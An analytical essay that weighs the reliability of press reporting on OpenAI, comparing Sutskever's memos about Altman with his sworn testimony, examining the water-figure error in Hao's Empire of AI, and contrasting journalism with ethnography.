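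Publishers also have direct financial links with the labs. The owners of The New Yorker, The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic, Vox, TIME and the Financial Times signed content agreements with OpenAI in 2024, which gives them some reason to avoid offending it. The New York Times, where Roose was a columnist, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, so it has some reason to welcome bad news about OpenAI.

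There is little sign that these interests determined what was published. Vox published Kelsey Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements less than two weeks before its parent company announced its deal with OpenAI. The Atlantic published an extract from Hao's book and Robinson's resignation essay after signing its own deal. Such a deal might still keep editors from starting some investigations, and outsiders would have nothing to examine in those cases.

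Some writers disclose their personal ties to a lab, as Platformer's does. Ties between sources also matter, but readers hear about them less often. Holden Karnofsky, the director who objected that OpenAI's reorganisation undervalued the nonprofit, is married to Daniela Amodei. He raised the objection before Anthropic existed, and the marriage doesn't make it wrong. But a reader who knows about the marriage is less likely to treat Karnofsky and the Amodeis as unconnected critics.

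### How writers check their work

Book publishers seldom check facts themselves, so authors who want checkers usually hire them. Hao did, and she explains her rules in her author's note. She reconstructed dialogue from people's memories, notes made at the time or, where she says so in an endnote, recordings. She or her checkers usually asked people to repeat remembered quotations several months later, to see whether the wording had changed. This is a sensible test of whether a memory is stable, though a stable memory can still be wrong. When she had no copy of a document, she generally paraphrased it instead of quoting.

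The note also explains the interview totals, which others often misreport. Hao conducted 300 interviews with 260 people, but some descriptions of the book give the figure as 300 people. Excluding the 90 current and former OpenAI employees leaves about 150 interviews with some 170 people, so some of those interviews must have included more than one person, unless the rounding is very loose. For claims about OpenAI, 90 is the most relevant figure.

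The New Yorker's own fact-checkers contact sources and go through the facts with them. Farrow told readers online that the first closing meeting for the Altman article, at which the text is settled, lasted nearly eight hours and covered every sentence. He added that there was more to know about one sensitive subject than the article made explicit. Checking also changed small details. When David Remnick, the magazine's editor, said on WNYC Studios' programme that the reporters had talked to Altman six times, Farrow corrected him, saying the final fact check had counted more than a dozen.

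Fact-checkers can confirm that a source said something and stands by it, compare the account with documents, and ask other people who were there. If only two people were in a room and they disagree, checkers can't tell who is right, so a careful magazine prints both versions.

Reporters also ask the people they criticise for comment, and the replies vary in how much they concede. OpenAI acknowledged that something happened over GPT-4 Turbo's safety approval but called it "not a big deal". Murati said that after she left OpenAI, the investor Josh Kushner called and told her he was concerned about her reputation, which the reporters took as a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said that this account did not "convey full context", and so objected to its emphasis but seemed to admit that the call took place. Altman's reply about the 2020 meeting was more useful, because he offered a different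 version that others could confirm or contradict.

"Altman does not recall" is the hardest reply to interpret. After his dismissal, Altman told Murati that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation, according to a person with knowledge of the conversation. The article adds in parentheses that Altman does not recall the exchange. thezvi is openly suspicious of such replies and in one case changes "doesn't remember" to "claims he does not remember". A person who isn't sure what documents might turn up has an obvious reason to prefer this answer to a denial. But Sutskever also forgot a great deal, and nobody accuses him of forgetting for convenience. The reply probably neither strengthens nor weakens the claim, which rests on one unnamed person, but it does show that Altman had a chance to deny it and didn't.

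A reader asked Farrow online whether the reporters gave less weight to replies they put in parentheses. Parentheses make a reply easy to skip, but they are partly a matter of house style, and readers are better off judging a reply by what it disputes.

### Sutskever's memos under oath

Sutskever's memos on Altman and Brockman are the best available test of reporting on the labs. Journalists described the memos for two years before lawyers questioned Sutskever, and more evidence came out at the trial in spring 2026.

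The earliest reporting was the least reliable. In November 2023 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, wrote that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery called Q*, and that the letter was one factor in Sam Altman's dismissal. Reuters said it had been unable to see the letter, and The Verge soon reported, also from an unnamed source, that the board had never received one. The directors have since given different reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

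In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati and Sutskever had taken concerns about Altman to the board, and that Murati had also written to Altman privately. A lawyer for Sutskever called the claim that he had approached the board categorically false. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman with the independent directors, who then asked him for supporting evidence, and that he thought they should dismiss Altman. The lawyer's statement could be literally true if a director raised the subject first. Even then it would look misleading, because most readers would have taken it to mean that Sutskever had played no such part.

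A year later Fortune (2025) summarised the reporting by saying that several executives, including those two, had questioned whether Altman was fit for the job. By then Hagey had described the memos in some detail. The New Yorker published much more from them in April 2026, six months after the deposition. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed at the trial in May that he had prepared the document at the board's request.

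| Point | In the press | Under oath | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's accusation | He told directors that Altman had a pattern of lying | He confirmed this in the deposition and at trial | Confirmed |
| Origin of the memo | In 2024 his lawyer denied that he had approached the board | Directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for it after talking with him | The denial was misleading |
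| Length | About 70 pages | 52 pages for the memo on Altman; a separate memo on Brockman | Probably compatible |
| People who helped | "Like-minded colleagues" | Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots; he showed the final text to nobody else at OpenAI, except perhaps her | Partly open |
| Time taken | Reuters: about a year gathering evidence | In the deposition, at least a year considering Altman's removal | Open |
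| Expected reaction of staff | They would cheer | They would not feel strongly | Corrected |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman misreported Kwon's advice on safety approval | Sutskever relied on Murati and didn't speak to Kwon | Partly confirmed |

The two page counts are probably consistent. Farrow and Marantz describe some seventy pages of material about Altman and Brockman, while the lawyers' 52 pages are the memo on Altman alone. The Brockman memo would then be about 18 pages long, but that is an inference, as nobody seems to have published its length. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they hadn't received the Brockman memo.

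It is unclear how long Sutskever spent on the memo. Reuters and The Standard both report that he testified at trial in May that he had collected examples for a year or more. In his October deposition, he said he had been *considering* Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal hadn't been feasible until the board's membership changed. He also said that a director had asked him whether he had screenshots, which sounds like a later and shorter task. He may have kept examples for a long time and assembled them quickly. But the two answers seem to differ slightly, so a headline based on only one of them will be too definite.

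The evidence for the GPT-4 Turbo episode is somewhat weaker than most retellings suggest. Kwon's Slack message is evidence that he didn't know where Altman had got his impression. Sutskever gave the episode its own section in the memo, with "lying" in the heading. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He said he had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on this, and later realised he had known it only second-hand. He said he hadn't since learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

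The deposition also contains facts that don't fit either side's usual story. Sutskever had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board because she had published an article praising Anthropic, which he thought was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. The weekend after the dismissal, the remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter, though he didn't know who had contacted whom. The talks ended very quickly.

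Witnesses under oath still have interests, and Sutskever runs a company that competes with OpenAI. But his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had more to lose than to gain by telling a court that its chief executive's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". That makes his testimony more credible on what he saw himself, but not on what he only heard from Murati.

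The verdict also did not settle who had told the truth. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". But Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours without ruling on the merits of his complaint, so the jurors didn't have to say which account of the firing they believed.

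The later reporting on the memos holds up well. Hagey, Farrow and Marantz described a real document, and its author has confirmed their main account of it under oath. The mistakes concern the timing and a recollection of what someone had expected. The reporting from 2023 was much worse than that from 2025. The deposition also shows that the author never checked what he put in the document, so even accurate quotations from it may repeat errors.

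### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

Hao's book contained a large error, though not about OpenAI. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In fact, it could have used about as much as they did.

She had printed her calculation in an endnote. Google's filing gave 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The local water authority had put the district's 2019 consumption at 5,097,946 litres. Dividing Google's annual figure by the district's gives 1,045.

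Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, pointed out on his blog that the result was impossible. The authority's figure would allow each resident about 0.2 litres a day, much less than a person needs to drink. He guessed that the figure was really in cubic metres, each of which is a thousand litres. Hao replied and sent him the document, which her side had obtained through a freedom of information request. It did say litres, but this was the authority's mistake. With the correct unit, the residents used about 5.1 billion litres, or roughly 160 litres each a day, and the ratio falls to 1.045.

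Hao publicly acknowledged the mistake in November 2025 (WIRED, 2025). The following month she published the corrected sentence and the arithmetic on her website (Hao, 2025), and accepted the criticism that a simple plausibility check would have caught the problem. She also changed a passage where she had written that AI might "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That figure was an estimate of water withdrawn, most of which power stations return to its source. By Masley's reading of the same study, actual consumption would be about a tenth as much.

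Hao and Masley still disagree about the Chilean figure. Google's 169 litres a second was the maximum it could draw, and Masley estimates from a Google site in Oregon that the centre would have used about a fifth of that. Hao chose not to lower the figure because researchers don't agree on how much to lower it by, and because companies can later ask for more water, as Amazon did in Spain. In her corrected sentence, she says only that the centre "could" use more water than the residents. That is defensible, though a reader might not realise that it describes an upper limit. Masley praised how she handled the corrections.

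The book had been out for about six months, with many reviews, before anyone caught the error. An official document was wrong, and she didn't catch the mistake when checking, perhaps because the result fitted the chapter's argument that AI companies take resources from poorer places. She could have missed errors in her chapters on OpenAI for the same reason, since a damaging anecdote would also fit her argument. Readers should probably be more careful with her numbers than with her quotations.

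The wrong water figure in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is not evidence that she misreported what happened at OpenAI. Her chapters on the company rest on interviews and internal messages, and the trial has since supported her account of what Murati and Sutskever thought of Altman. But those chapters are harder for outsiders to check. Masley needed only the endnote and some division to find the mistake in the water figure. Nobody can check an unnamed employee's memory of a meeting that way, so a comparable error in the OpenAI chapters could go unnoticed for much longer.

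### Journalism compared with ethnography

Long-term ethnography would fix some of these problems and bring others of its own.

| | Journalism on the labs | Ethnography |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agreed conversation by conversation; reporters may describe people who refuse to take part | Normally sought from everyone studied, often under the supervision of an ethics board |
| Anonymity | An exception that a source asks for | The usual practice |
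| Reproducibility | Others can sometimes obtain the same documents | Field notes normally stay private, but the researcher explains the method |
| Time in the field | Hours to weeks on the premises; a year or more of interviews | Usually a year or more among the people studied |

Journalists can write about people without their consent, which ethnographers normally need. Hagey's article on the dismissal described what Sutskever felt and expected, but he testified that he hadn't spoken to her for it and didn't know who had. If journalists needed consent, powerful people could veto any story by refusing an interview. A lab could stop an ethnographic study by telling its staff not to consent.

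Ethnographers protect people by changing names and details. This works well in a large town, but OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven members, and colleagues would recognise any of them from a single anecdote. Disguising them might mean removing the facts that made the account worth reading. Journalists name people when they can, which lets others contradict the account.

Neither the reporting nor the social science can be reproduced the way an experiment can. The reporting on the memos comes closer than might be expected, because Hagey, the New Yorker's reporters and the lawyers all worked from the same material. Social scientists are better at explaining whom they missed. Field and colleagues, for example, published how many people they invited and how many accepted. None of the long accounts of the labs seems to give a refusal rate.

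The biggest difference between reporting and ethnography is timing. Farrow said he spent a year immersed in the Altman story, but he worked mostly from interviews and documents about past events. An ethnographer on a safety team would see what people did before they knew the outcome, including in weeks when nothing went wrong. But a year with the same colleagues might make the researcher protective of them. Ethnographers also don't routinely ask the people they describe to answer specific accusations, and such answers are some of the most informative material in the reporting on Altman.

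### A scale of evidence

The table ranks four claims from the accounts of OpenAI by the evidence behind them, with the best supported first.

| Evidence | Claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A document from the time, confirmed by its author under oath | Sutskever told directors that Altman had a consistent pattern of lying | Whether his examples were accurate |
| A message from the time, with a second-hand report | Altman told Murati that, according to Kwon, GPT-4 Turbo didn't need safety approval | Altman's exact words, and whether he lied or misunderstood |
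| Several unnamed people with direct knowledge | The Superalignment team had 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute | How they measured it; OpenAI has published no figure |
| One unnamed person | Some OpenAI researchers believed AGI would bring "a rapture" | Whether the people described would recognise the belief |

A named person's first-hand account, such as Robinson's description of safety work at OpenAI, belongs between the second and third rows. He wasn't under oath, but he gave his name, so former colleagues can contradict him.

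The grades apply to narrow claims. The evidence that Sutskever accused Altman of lying is about as good as evidence gets, but whether Altman lied to his colleagues is a separate question, and each alleged lie needs its own grade. A claim's grade can also rise when better evidence appears. In March 2024, The New York Times reported on Murati's private memo to Altman based on descriptions from unnamed people. Two years later the memo was an exhibit at a public trial, and anyone could read her complaint that "constant panic" over projects and goals was producing "chaos and churn".
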